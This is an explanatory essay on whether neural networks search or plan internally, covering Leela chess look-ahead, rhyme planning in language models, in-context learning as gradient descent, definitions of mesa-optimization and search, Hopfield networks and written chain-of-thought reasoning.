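In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network preferred. A program that tried both moves and compared the estimates would therefore almost always choose the correct one. The network can produce both estimates, but it doesn't compare them within one pass. Leela's tree search does make such comparisons, and it finds the correct move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when limited to eight positions and in 99.1% when limited to 2,048.

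The estimate before the move is also close to an average of the estimates after each legal move m, weighted by the probability P(m) that the network gives the move:

V(now) ≈ Σ P(m) · V(after m).

For forgotten puzzles, the average on the right is 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. A program that searched one move ahead would take the highest value instead of the average, which would give at least 75.6%. The network's estimate clearly doesn't reflect the best available line, though the match doesn't show how the network calculates it.

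### Look-ahead or familiar patterns?

A critic in an online discussion of the 2024 study doubted that it showed even look-ahead. The critic suspected that the network instead recognizes patterns spanning several moves. It might learn, for example, that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. With more training, it would learn the exceptions, such as when a black bishop can drop back to h6 and block the checkmate.

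A pattern recognizer would also need information about whether h4 is available to the rook, so patching that square would harm it too. According to the critic, the study's methods can't distinguish the two explanations even in principle, because both require the same information and differ in how the network arrives at it. The critic used "look-ahead" to mean a general procedure that predicts moves, goes through the resulting positions and assesses them. If no training game had shown a bishop blocking this checkmate, a pattern recognizer would miss the block, while a network that looked ahead would find it.

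Erik Jenner, the study's lead author, replied that he saw a continuum from specific to general. A network might learn about the bishop's block only for a rook on h4, or for rooks anywhere on the h-file, or for all checkmates by rooks. It might also apply the same idea to trapping a queen. A simple tree search that works equally well in every kind of position would be at the far end. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle. He agreed that it probably doesn't run a general algorithm in the broadest sense, but thought the attention heads suggested that it uses the same mechanisms to consider future moves in many kinds of position.

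The critic answered that the argument didn't need a sharp boundary, because some networks that clearly only recognize patterns would produce the same experimental results. The critic also thought breadth was the wrong measure. Strong human players can recognize a familiar combination at a glance, but calculating an unfamiliar one takes effort and lets them find moves their experience would not suggest.

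Later work by Cruz gives each side some support. The head in layer 12 responds to similar arrangements of target squares whether they occur in moves one to three, three to five or five to seven, which suggests that the network reuses a mechanism. But this head matters more when the line ends in checkmate, and another matters more when it doesn't, which looks more like specialization. Cruz could not determine whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

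The critic proposed a thought experiment to separate the two explanations. A network is trained both to choose the best move and to predict whether the position leads to a forced checkmate. The examples that teach checkmate prediction leave out one tactical motif (a recurring type of combination), which remains in the examples that teach moves. The network would still learn to play the combination, and the experiment would test whether it can also tell that the combination ends in checkmate.

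A network that looks ahead should succeed, because it can follow the moves it has learned and assess the final position. If the network relies on patterns instead, it should fail, because its training never paired this pattern with a forced checkmate. The critic expected a success rate at or near zero.

Jenner expected the network to predict the checkmates correctly if the motif was very narrow. He was much less sure about a broad motif, such as all checkmates on the opponent's back row, but thought success plausible if the two outputs were simple and shared most of the network. He thought success was less likely if they shared less computation.

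The two sides therefore disagree most clearly about narrow motifs, but success on those would not settle whether the network looks ahead. The shared layers might learn from the move examples to recognize a winning attack, and the checkmate output could use that feature without following any moves. Researchers would also need to patch the squares of the later moves and see whether the checkmate prediction changes in the way the new position requires. If they add a bishop that can block the final check in a way no training example has shown, a network that looks ahead should stop predicting checkmate.

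## Does a language model compare rhymes before it writes a line?

A language model writing the second line of a rhyming couplet has a harder scheduling problem than a chess network, because the rhyme comes last and the words before it have to lead up to it. The model could choose a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, or it could choose one beforehand and write towards it. If it chooses beforehand, it may or may not compare several rhymes first.

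### "Rabbit" and "habit"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its most likely second line is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise.

Researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's feedforward layers using 30 million features, each of which tends to respond to one recognizable thing, such as a word or a sound. For a given output, they traced which features had strengthened which others, then tested the resulting diagram by changing features in the original model.

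Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline token after the first line, before the model had written any of the second. The "rabbit" features helped produce the word "like" in the second line, by activating features for comparisons, and later promoted the word "rabbit" at the end. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". In another test, they suppressed the features for both words and activated a "green" feature from a different poem, which affected the last word only when they did it at the newline.

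The researchers also inserted "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. After a first line ending in "gentle light", the model's own second line ended in "peaceful night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The whole line leads up to the new word, even though it doesn't rhyme with "light".

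Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their features don't cover every word. Anthropic has since reported similar evidence of planning in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. When a method translated the model's activations into ordinary sentences, those sentences included "rabbit" as the planned ending ahead of time.

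### Planning without alternatives

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning by two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that the model has an internal representation of a word or concept that causes it to output that word later, not just as the next token. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to write words beforehand that suit the planned one. A model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so this would only be forward planning.

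Neither condition requires the model to consider alternatives. A model that represents a single word and writes towards it is planning, but it isn't searching under the generate-and-evaluate definition.

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the next word would be "accountant". Only the largest model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and the two smallest always chose "a". Features for words like "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Removing these features made "an" less likely, and strengthening them fivefold where a model had failed made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect where the right answer was "a", which the models choose by default.

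For couplets, the models mostly used features for sounds, such as the vowel and final consonant of "stayed", instead of features for a planned word. The rhyme had little influence on the beginning of the second line. Near the end of that line, other features directed attention back to the end of the first line and brought its sounds forward.

When the researchers replaced these sounds with those of another couplet, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. To test whether the earlier words in the line had helped produce the new rhyme, they removed the last word and had the model supply it again with the intervention still in place. The model reached the new rhyme about as often from its original line as from the line it had written under the intervention. So there was forward planning but little sign of backward planning, in which a model chooses earlier words to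 lead up to the rhyme. In a few couplets, features for a specific word became active slightly early, such as "night" before "in the night", which suggests that larger models may plan short phrases.

### Which models plan, and at which token?

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They averaged a model's activations over first lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference at a single token, a technique known as steering. Steering at the last word of the first line could change the rhyme in every model, but steering at the newline had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

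Ma and Rui (2026) found much the same in *Where's the Plan?*, using activation patching on models with up to 70 billion parameters. They copied activations from a couplet whose first line ended in a different word, such as "fear" instead of "fright". The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when they copied the activations from every layer at one token.

| Model | Last word of first line | Newline |
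|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

In Gemma 3 27B, patching one layer at a time worked at the last word until around layer 30, then worked at the newline instead. Five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the newline's effect, though this estimate is based on only five pairs of prompts. Probes could also predict the rhyming word from the newline in the largest Qwen and Llama models, but patching shows that these models hardly use the information there.

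An effect at the last word of the first line is weak evidence of planning, because that word determines the rhyme and a model that used it only when producing the rhyme would show the same effect. Ma and Rui's prompts also included the first few words of the second line, so their test couldn't show whether the model would have begun the line differently.

Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words in a line already favour its rhyme. They took second lines that a model had written, deleted the first line and the last word, and had the model fill in the missing word. If the model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick", the words before "trick" should favour that rhyme even when the model can't see "brick". All 23 models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. When the lines had been written under steering towards a new rhyme, the models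 produced that rhyme about as often as they produced the original rhyme for ordinary lines.

This conflicts with Hanna and Ameisen's result for couplets, since both papers tested Qwen3 models. Their different methods may explain the conflict. Hanna and Ameisen left their intervention in place while the model supplied the last word, so the intervention could produce the new rhyme after either line and hide a small contribution from the other words. Maar and colleagues removed every source of the rhyme except the line itself. But their better-than-chance result doesn't show that small models plan well.

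The papers' findings also differ on how large a model has to be to plan ahead. Maar and colleagues found signs of planning in models with as few as 1 billion parameters, in question answering as well as poetry. In question answering, for example, steering a model from the answer "eye" to "heart" made it more likely to write "a" instead of "an" before the answer. Hanna and Ameisen found reliable planning on their a/an task only at 14 billion parameters.

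Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for a plan at the newline in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Inserting a word there changed the next word but not the rhyme. In one set of tests on Gemma 2 2B, the inserted word "around" became the first word of 703 of 720 lines. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about", which still ends with the required rhyme. Jacopin then replaced all the newline's activations with those from a poem that differed only in its rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

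This agrees with the other evidence that small models don't keep a usable plan at the newline. Jacopin calls the plan "not recovered" rather than refuted, because a much larger model such as Claude 3.5 Haiku may work differently.

### Early commitment

A model might also settle on a word without comparing it with others, and then keep it. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) uses "prolepsis" for a pattern in which a network commits to an answer in its earlier layers, attention heads carry the answer forward, and no later layer corrects it, even if it is wrong. The paper reports this pattern for rhymes in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and for factual recall in the Llama model.

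"Early" here refers to layers within a forward pass, not to words in a line. The first version of the paper presented its results as a replication of the newline finding, but a July 2026 note corrects this. The interventions worked at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word, when there was no line left to plan.

To test whether later layers could reverse a commitment, Jacopin inserted "around" from layer 22 onwards, which raised its probability from almost zero to 45.7%. Jacopin then inserted a competing word, "back", in layers 23 to 25, at up to twice the strength. The probability of "around" rose slightly, to 50.9%, while "back" reached only about 0.001%. Jacopin concludes that the commitment is irrevocable.

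The experiment doesn't establish this for the model's own choices. The commitment was artificial, and the intervention kept adding "around" in the same layers where "back" was supposed to displace it. Jacopin also acknowledges that transformers may generally preserve a strong preference without any special mechanism.

Even a natural commitment to a rhyme wouldn't show whether the model had compared candidates first, since a program with a stored answer sticks to it as firmly as one that has compared several. Jacopin writes that both small models "search", partly because rhyming words appear in their intermediate layers, but words can appear there without the model comparing them.

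### Candidates, scores and selection

Claude 3.5 Haiku provides the best evidence that a model represents candidate rhymes. "Rabbit" and "habit" are both complete candidates with separate features, and the "habit" feature is active even though the model chooses "rabbit". Suppressing the "rabbit" feature makes the model choose "habit" instead.

Most of the open models seem to represent less than this. Maar and colleagues could steer rhyme families such as "-ight" more successfully than particular words. When they tried to switch a line's ending between "night" and "light", they changed the intended word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. A model that stores only "-ight" has a condition that the last word must meet, but no list of words to compare until it reaches that word.

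The obvious score for "rabbit" and "habit" is how active their features are, much as a route's strength is its score in the Sokoban network. But this activity may measure only how strongly the context suggests each word. Suppose the sound of "grab it" adds 3 to both words and the carrot adds 2 to "rabbit". "Rabbit" then scores 5 and "habit" scores 3. These totals are useful because they favour a word that fits both the rhyme and the subject, but the cat, dog and bird classifier adds up evidence for its labels in the same way. If the classifier isn't searching, adding up evidence isn't enough to make this a search either.

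A more demanding evaluation would work out something further about each possible word, such as whether a sensible line could lead to it. Lindsey and colleagues traced how "rabbit" influenced the words before it, but they did not trace any influence of those possible earlier words on the choice of "rabbit". The results of inserting words suggest that the model makes no such check after the newline. If it tested its planned word for rhyme, it should have rejected "green" after "light", but it wrote a line leading up to "green". This evidence isn't conclusive, because the insertion may have been strong enough to override a check.

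It is also unclear when the model selects a word. The lines ending in "rabbit" and "habit" both begin "His hunger was", so both words could remain candidates until the model writes "like" or "a". Choosing that token could determine the rhyme without any earlier step that compares the two words. The published interventions show that the plan at the newline influences the line, but not that the model has already settled on one word at that point.

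So Claude 3.5 Haiku plans, with more than one possible ending available. Whether it searches depends on whether it also evaluates and compares those endings, which nobody has yet found it doing.

### An experiment to separate planning from search

Suppressing "rabbit" can't show whether the model compares the two words, because "habit" was already active and could take over without any comparison. A better experiment would leave both words' features alone and give the model a reason to reject "rabbit". The prompt could say that the last word of the poem must not contain the letter r, which rules out "rabbit" but not "habit" and has nothing to do with carrots or rhymes. Researchers would then measure both words' features at the newline, layer by layer, before the model writes anything.

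If the model searches at this point, "rabbit" should lead in the earlier layers and "habit" should overtake it in later ones. The second line should then build towards "habit" from the start. If the model just writes towards the word that the context evokes most strongly, "rabbit" should stay ahead at the newline. The model would then either break the rule or switch to another word near the end of the line.

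A switch from "rabbit" to "habit" wouldn't be enough to show that the model checks words against the rule, because the rule is part of the context and might activate "habit" directly. Researchers would also need to find the activations that record whether each word breaks the rule. Changing only the record for "rabbit", so that it passes, should make the model favor "rabbit" again, and marking "habit" as forbidden should make the model stop favoring it. Researchers could then repeat the test with other words and rules. If damaging one component disrupted the check for all of them, the candidates would share an evaluation function.

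The experiment needs a model that represents individual words at the newline and can follow the rule. Some language models struggle with spelling rules because they receive text as tokens instead of letters, so a rule about meaning or syllable count might work better. Gemma 3 27B is the most promising open model, since it uses the newline and responds somewhat to steering towards single words. If "rabbit" stayed ahead at the newline, researchers would still have to repeat the measurements after each word of the second line, because the comparison might happen only when the model has to choose between "like" and "a".

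## Is improving a single answer step by step a form of search?

A model that switches from "rabbit" to "habit" has at least two endings available, but many algorithms work on one answer at a time and adjust it until it is good enough. Gradient descent is the best known of these. Hubinger and colleagues count it as an optimizer, but it is less clear that it scores options and picks the best.

### One problem, three methods

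Suppose a program has to find the number w that minimizes (w − 3)². The answer is 3, and the program can find it in several ways.

Hill climbing tries the neighbours of its current number and moves to the better one if it beats the current number. Starting from 0, where the expression equals 9, it might try −1 and 1. These give 16 and 4, so it moves to 1. It then moves to 2 and then to 3, where it stops because both neighbours are worse.

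Gradient descent uses the slope of the expression, which is 2(w − 3). At each step it multiplies the slope by a step size, here 0.25, and subtracts the result from w.

| Step | w | Slope at w | Next w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −6 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −3 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 2.25 | −1.5 | 2.625 |

Algebra takes one step. The slope is zero at the lowest point, so 2(w − 3) = 0 and w = 3.

Hill climbing generates candidates, evaluates them and selects among them, so it can't end up with a worse answer than it started with. Algebra produces a single answer without comparing it to any others. Gradient descent is harder to classify. It produces a series of possible answers and uses the slope at each one as feedback, but it never calculates (w − 3)² for any of them, and it returns the last one only because it is the last. If the step size is 1.25, gradient descent goes from 0 to 7.5 and then to −3.75,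 moving further from the minimum at 3 each time without detecting the problem.

People often add the comparison between candidates that step-by-step improvement lacks. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, trained small transformers for up to 20,000 passes through the data, measured their error on separate examples every 100 passes and kept the version with the lowest error. In this procedure, gradient descent generates as many as 200 candidates for selection.

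Plain gradient descent fits the wording of the 2019 definition, but it fits the generate-and-evaluate definition only if we count the slope as an evaluation and the step as a selection. Someone who looks inside a network for rejected alternatives could miss gradient descent.

### A gradient step made of attention

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a new task from examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. One hypothesis is that the forward pass runs gradient descent on the examples.

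von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how a single attention layer could take one such step. The task is linear regression. The prompt contains N pairs of an input xᵢ and an output yᵢ, followed by a new input x, and the network has to predict the output for x. Suppose that it predicts Wx, where W is a set of adjustable numbers. The loss is the average squared error on the examples, divided by two:

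L(W) = (1/2N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)².

One step of gradient descent with step size η changes W, and this changes the prediction for x by

(η/N) Σ (yᵢ − Wxᵢ)(xᵢ · x).

An attention layer can calculate exactly this sum. It takes a vector from each position in the text, multiplies it by a dot product and adds up the results. If the vector is the current error on example i, yᵢ − Wxᵢ, and the dot product is xᵢ · x, the layer outputs the change that gradient descent would make. This holds for linear attention, which leaves out the softmax that standard transformers apply to the dot products.

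The examples (1, 3) and (2, 6) follow the rule "multiply by 3", so the right answer for the new input 4 is 12. The loss is 1.25(w − 3)², and a step size of 0.2 gives the same values of w as before. The first layer starts from w = 0, so its errors are 3 and 6. The dot products are 4 and 8, and the prediction becomes 0.1 × (3 × 4 + 6 × 8) = 6. The layer also updates the errors on the examples for the next layer.

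| Layer | Errors on the examples before the layer | Prediction after the layer | Equivalent w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 6 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 and 3 | 9 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 and 1.5 | 10.5 | 2.625 |

An observer calculates the last column by dividing each prediction by 4. The network stores the errors and the prediction, but it has no activation for w and never computes the loss. Von Oswald and colleagues describe the layer as updating the data instead of the weights.

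### What training produces

To test whether training leads to this construction, von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear attention layers on regression problems, using new problems at every step. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights closely matched the constructed ones. Averaging the two sets of weights gave a layer that performed just as well, and the trained and constructed layers failed in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. The matching weights are much stronger evidence than similar predictions alone would be.

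There is also a mathematical reason for the match. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, for regression data of this kind, no other setting of a single linear attention layer achieves a lower loss. But the same proof makes the step look less like a search. Starting from zero, one step of gradient descent gives

w₁ = η Σ yᵢxᵢ,

which is just a weighted sum of the examples. A layer that computes it produces one answer from a formula, as algebra does.

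Deeper networks take more steps, but they don't just repeat this one. Networks with five linear attention layers beat five steps of plain gradient descent. A variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at every step matched the networks almost perfectly, once the researchers tuned two numbers per layer. Averaging the weights no longer worked, so the evidence for deeper networks comes mainly from their behavior.

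In a second paper, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers in a way closer to how language models learn, by having them predict the next item in a sequence. The items were numerical vectors, and each sequence followed its own random rule. The first layer learned to copy the previous item to the current position, giving later layers input-output pairs to learn from. As sequences got longer, the errors of standard transformers with three and seven attention layers fell almost exactly as much as the errors of an algorithm the researchers had derived, run for three and seven steps. They had tuned this algorithm to perform as well as possible, not to imitate the networks. Probes could also predict the next item better from later layers than from earlier ones.

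That algorithm uses its layers to transform the current input so that a single gradient step at the end gives nearly the best possible prediction. It doesn't produce a series of successively better answers. The trained networks with only linear attention seemed both to transform the input and to improve their predictions from layer to layer.

Other networks seem to learn something close to the algebraic solution. For a single input variable, the best prediction is

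ȳ + (C/V)(x − x̄),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the examples, V measures how much the inputs vary and C how much inputs and outputs vary together. Linear attention can multiply and add but not divide. Transformers also contain a normalization step, however, which divides a vector by its own spread, and Hagiwara showed that a two-layer network can use this step to divide by V.

In two of ten training runs, the factor by which the network's normalization scaled its activations had a correlation above 0.9 with 1/V. In one of these two networks, a single activation carried almost the whole answer. The most accurate of the ten networks had a correlation of only 0.51, so it probably used another method. A network that is good at regression may therefore be improving an answer step by step, calculating it directly or doing something nobody has identified.

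### Do language models do this?

These networks were all small and trained on artificial sequences. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) tested the hypothesis on LLaMA-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text. They pointed out that the 2022 construction requires more than 99.99% of the weights in some matrices to be zero, which is far from true of LLaMA.

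They also compared how the two kinds of learning respond to the order of the examples. Gradient descent that averages over all examples gives the same result in any order, but the model's answers changed when the researchers rearranged the examples in the prompt. This doesn't rule out every version of the hypothesis, because gradient descent that takes examples one at a time can depend on their order. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, the construction takes this form when each position can draw only on earlier ones, as in a language model. But Shen and colleagues found that the model was much more sensitive to order than two common order-dependent variants of gradient descent.

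Finally, they fine-tuned the model on the examples instead of putting them in the prompt. The two methods favoured different next words, and fine-tuning needed far more examples. The fine-tuned model classified 42% of news articles correctly with 8 examples and 69% with 512. These results are evidence against the idea that in-context learning works like fine-tuning, but the researchers could not test every smaller set of weights that the model might in effect be adjusting. They concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

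Later work has not settled the matter. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 8 to 32 billion parameters predict the values of unfamiliar functions about as well as Gaussian process regression, a standard statistical method, and much better than a method that copies the most similar example. The models are evidently doing more than looking up examples, but many algorithms could produce errors of that size. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, studied prompts that contain earlier answers and their scores. They proved that attention can combine these answers in a way that resembles a step of reinforcement learning, though the correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions. Several language models attended more strongly to examples with higher scores. This setup clearly has candidates and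 scores, but both were in the prompt before the forward pass began.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *Learning without training*. They showed that adding text to a prompt has exactly the same effect on a transformer block's output as a certain change to the weights of its feedforward network, although the model never computes that change. The effect of reading a prompt token by token can therefore be described as a series of gradient steps.

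But any series of changes can be described this way, as Dherin and colleagues note. Suppose a number goes from 0 to 5 and then to 2. With a step size of 1, this is gradient descent on the loss −5w, followed by gradient descent on the loss 3w. Once we know where a step went, we can always invent a loss that produces it. Dherin and colleagues argue that the interesting part of their result is that the gradients measure how much each new token changes the output of attention. To show that a network runs gradient descent in a more substantial sense, researchers have to choose the loss first, as von Oswald and colleagues did with squared error on the examples.

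Training can produce gradient descent within a forward pass, at least in small networks that learn regression. Nobody has shown that a language model trained on ordinary text does the same.

### Is it mesa-optimization?

Both papers by von Oswald and colleagues describe their networks as mesa-optimizers, and the 2023 paper calls its results a "concrete toy model" of what Hubinger and colleagues had predicted.

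In an online discussion of this work, one critic accepted that the networks meet the 2019 definition but thought this showed little. The critic argued that people worry about mesa-optimizers because a network might pursue some outcome in the world, whereas minimizing a regression loss, like minimizing most mathematical functions, is harmless. Another participant replied that if only systems that pursue outcomes counted as optimizers, the gradient descent that trains networks wouldn't count either. This is a convincing point about the definition, which doesn't require a system to pursue outcomes. But the critic is right that the result is little evidence of whether networks will learn to plan.

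A different objection is that the trained layers don't explicitly represent an objective. Some programs can calculate the slope of any function they are given, but these layers calculate only one formula, which happens to be the slope of the squared error. To minimize the absolute error instead, a layer would have to replace each error with its sign, and the network has no part that could be swapped to make this change. According to this objection, a system that can't take on a new objective shouldn't count as an optimizer, since one can invent an objective for any program.

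A further question is how much flexibility would be enough. A network might switch between minimizing three kinds of error depending on the prompt, or it might have a single weight that a researcher can change to switch between them. It is hard to say when such a change gives the same optimizer a new objective and when it creates a different optimizer.

Researchers specified squared error in advance, and the trained weights of the one-layer networks matched it, so the regression networks' objective is not merely invented. But the networks represent only the errors needed to calculate the loss. On a strict reading of "explicitly represented", their objective is built in, and they are not mesa-optimizers.

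### Trying candidates or solving problems

Ivan Vendrov and John Wentworth disagreed about the word "search" in the comments on Vendrov's post *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*. Wentworth had argued that training would favour networks with an explicit search and a simple objective, because a search is a compact way to produce good behaviour. Vendrov replied that how much computation a program needs matters more than how compact it is. A program that tries many options can be very short but takes a lot of computing to run, and a network has to produce its answer in a fixed number of steps. He therefore expected training to favour something more efficient.

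Vendrov used "search" to mean a process that "evaluates a number of candidates before returning the best one". On this definition, a process is more search-like the more candidates it considers. Wentworth used the word for a process that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it or scores well. One way to do this is to list actions and evaluate their consequences, which he called "brute force search" and considered very inefficient.

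| Method | Vendrov's definition | Wentworth's definition |
|---|---|---|
| A* | Search | Search |
| Gradient descent | Search | Search |
| Human problem solving | Not very search-like | Search |
| Gauss-Jordan elimination | Not search | Search, according to Vendrov |
| Lookup table | Not search | Not search if it covers few problems |

Vendrov and Wentworth agreed about gradient descent for different reasons. Vendrov said that on realistic problems it evaluates the objective for millions of candidates. Wentworth said that it follows slopes, so almost none of its work is evaluating the consequences of actions. The example with (w − 3)² supports Wentworth's description. It also shows that gradient descent doesn't strictly meet Vendrov's definition, because it neither evaluates the objective nor returns the best value it has visited.

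Vendrov also told another commenter that a network that ran five steps of gradient descent and then acted would not be very search-like, because most of the optimization would come from whatever had set up the starting point and the error signal. By that standard, the transformers that fit regressions hardly search.

The two definitions differ more clearly on human problem solving. Wentworth and Vendrov both thought that people spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, and evaluate few complete solutions, perhaps a few dozen by Vendrov's estimate. Wentworth considered this advanced search, while Vendrov considered it mostly something else. Vendrov's view awkwardly implies that A* becomes less of a search as its estimates of the remaining distance improve, because it has to explore fewer positions. Vendrov accepted this in general terms, writing that with an infinitely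 efficient search, "you never even consider suboptimal actions".

Gauss-Jordan elimination, which poses a problem for Wentworth's use of the word "search", solves systems of linear equations by combining them until each contains a single unknown. Given x + y = 5 and x − y = 1, subtracting the second from the first gives 2y = 4, so y = 2 and x = 3. The method works on any such system that has a unique solution, and it never involves trying a wrong value. Vendrov thought it would be strange to call this a search. Wentworth replied that he uses "search" and a narrow sense of "optimization" to mean nearly the same thing, but he did not say whether he would call this method a search.

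Another commenter objected that Wentworth's definition covers every way of solving problems, including lookup tables, which only store answers. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods that work on only a small number of problems. But this also seems to exclude Wirth's program for the eight queens puzzle, which solves one problem by trying and rejecting hundreds of partial boards, and a chess engine, which can only play chess. A large enough lookup table could cover more problems than either.

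Vendrov's definition has the opposite weakness. It is based on how a system arrives at an answer, but it counts ordinary classifiers as search unless it also requires something like shared machinery.

The two definitions also support different predictions. Vendrov expected that trained networks would rarely try out many options, while Wentworth expected that they would learn general methods for solving problems. Both could be right about the same network. An experiment that finds no rejected candidates would support Vendrov without counting against Wentworth, who never claimed that there had to be any.

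### Objectives that exist only in the mathematics

Designers sometimes define part of a network by an objective that the finished program doesn't contain. In their 2023 paper, von Oswald and colleagues built a "mesa-layer", which fits a linear rule Φ to the pairs of vectors kᵢ and vᵢ that it has received so far. They define the rule as

Φ = argmin [½ Σ ‖vᵢ − Φkᵢ‖² + ‖Φ‖² / 2λ],

where "argmin" means the option with the lowest score and the last term keeps the numbers in Φ small. Read literally, this describes a search through all possible rules. But there is an exact formula for the best rule, and the layer calculates its output from that formula, updating one matrix as each new token arrives. It never compares two versions of Φ.

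In an equilibrium network, the same layer runs repeatedly until its activations stop changing. Imagine one with a single activation w and the update

new w = 0.5w + 1.5.

Starting from 0, it goes to 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625, and converges to 3. This is the gradient descent from the first example with the terms rearranged, since w − 0.25 × 2(w − 3) equals 0.5w + 1.5. An analyst could say that the network minimizes (w − 3)², minimizes 7(w − 3)² with a smaller step size, or halves a number and adds 1.5. All three descriptions are correct, but only the last one includes operations that the network carries out.

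Hopfield networks are the classic example of settling. Each unit has the value 1 or −1, and each pair of units has a connection with a weight. To update a unit, the network multiplies each other unit's value by the weight of its connection to that unit and adds the results. The unit becomes 1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. Suppose there are three units, with a weight of 1 between the first and second and −1 for the other two pairs. If the units start at (1, −1, −1), the sum for the second unit is 1 + 1 = 2, so it switches to 1. After that, no unit changes.

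One can define an energy for such a network by multiplying the values of each pair of units by the weight between them, adding up the results and reversing the sign of the total. In the example, the energy falls from 1 to −3. As long as each connection has the same weight in both directions and the units update one at a time, no update can raise the energy. The network therefore always settles in a state where changing any single unit would not lower the energy.

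This resembles hill climbing, in which a unit would try both values and keep the one that gives the lower energy, but here the unit only checks the sign of one sum. No unit computes the whole network's energy, and no part of the network compares its final state with others. In the example, the opposite state (−1, −1, 1) also has an energy of −3, and the starting values alone determine which of the two the network reaches.

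The energy function also depends on the weights being symmetric. If two units have a weight of 1 in one direction and −1 in the other, the first unit copies the second, and the second takes the opposite value of the first. Under the same update rule as before, they never settle, and no energy function could fall every time one of them changes.

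## When a model writes out its reasoning, where does the search happen?

A language model given the map with three routes to the station might write that the bridge route is 4 + 5 = 9 kilometres, the town route 3 + 4 = 7 and the river route 2 + 6 = 8, so the town route is the shortest. The text contains all three candidates, their scores and the choice. Developers now train many language models to write reasoning like this before answering, sometimes for thousands of tokens.

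Written reasoning therefore looks like the clearest case of search in a neural network. In *Goal oriented cognition in “a single forward pass”*, a discussion between the forum users habryka and dxu, one of them could picture a search happening over the course of a full answer but had trouble imagining it in one forward pass. The other replied that a human brain can also do only so much in half a second, so general reasoning must come from repeated computation. Whether the written comparison produces the answer is a separate question.

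### One circuit or several copies

Writing out its reasoning lets a model use the same weights to evaluate every candidate. Suppose measuring a route takes a circuit of 100 units in three consecutive layers. If the model writes about the routes one after another, it can run this circuit once for each. If it has to measure all three routes at a single token position in a single pass, it needs a separate copy of the circuit for each route, because each weight acts only once per pass at that position. The three copies could work side by side, which takes 300 units, or one after another, which takes nine layers.

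The copies aren't needed if the routes appear at different positions in the prompt, because the same circuit can measure each route at its own position, and a later layer can compare the results.

In 2024, a researcher ran a small experiment to compare these arrangements in GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Each question listed several options, consisting of an index and some digits, and asked which option had the largest digit at its index, counting from 0. For example:

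- A: index 2, digits 3, 2, 1
- B: index 0, digits 2, 1, 3
- C: index 1, digits 2, 3, 1

The digits at those places are 1, 2 and 3, so the answer is C. To find it, a model has to compute a value for each candidate and take the argmax. The model explained its answer first in one version of the test and could write only a letter in the other two. If the instructions came before the list, the model could look up each digit at that option's tokens. With the instructions after the list, nothing before the end indicated that the digits were needed, so the whole search had to fit into the last few positions.

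| Version | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation first | Did best | Did best |
| Letter only, instructions before the list | Failed | Partly succeeded |
| Letter only, instructions after the list | Failed | Failed |

The failures in the last row may have little to do with comparing candidates. GPT-4 Turbo did almost as badly when it only had to give the digit of a single option and the instructions came last, so it may have had no scores to compare. GPT-3.5 Turbo was better at this, for unknown reasons. The researcher had not tuned the prompts, and both models are now several generations old, so the results are better evidence of the effect of the arrangement than of what current models can do in one pass.

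The argument about copies also has an exception, because a network could evaluate candidates at positions whose text it doesn't otherwise need. The researcher thought this strategy would be complicated to learn, but the small transformer that climbs trees from the goal stores path fragments at such positions.

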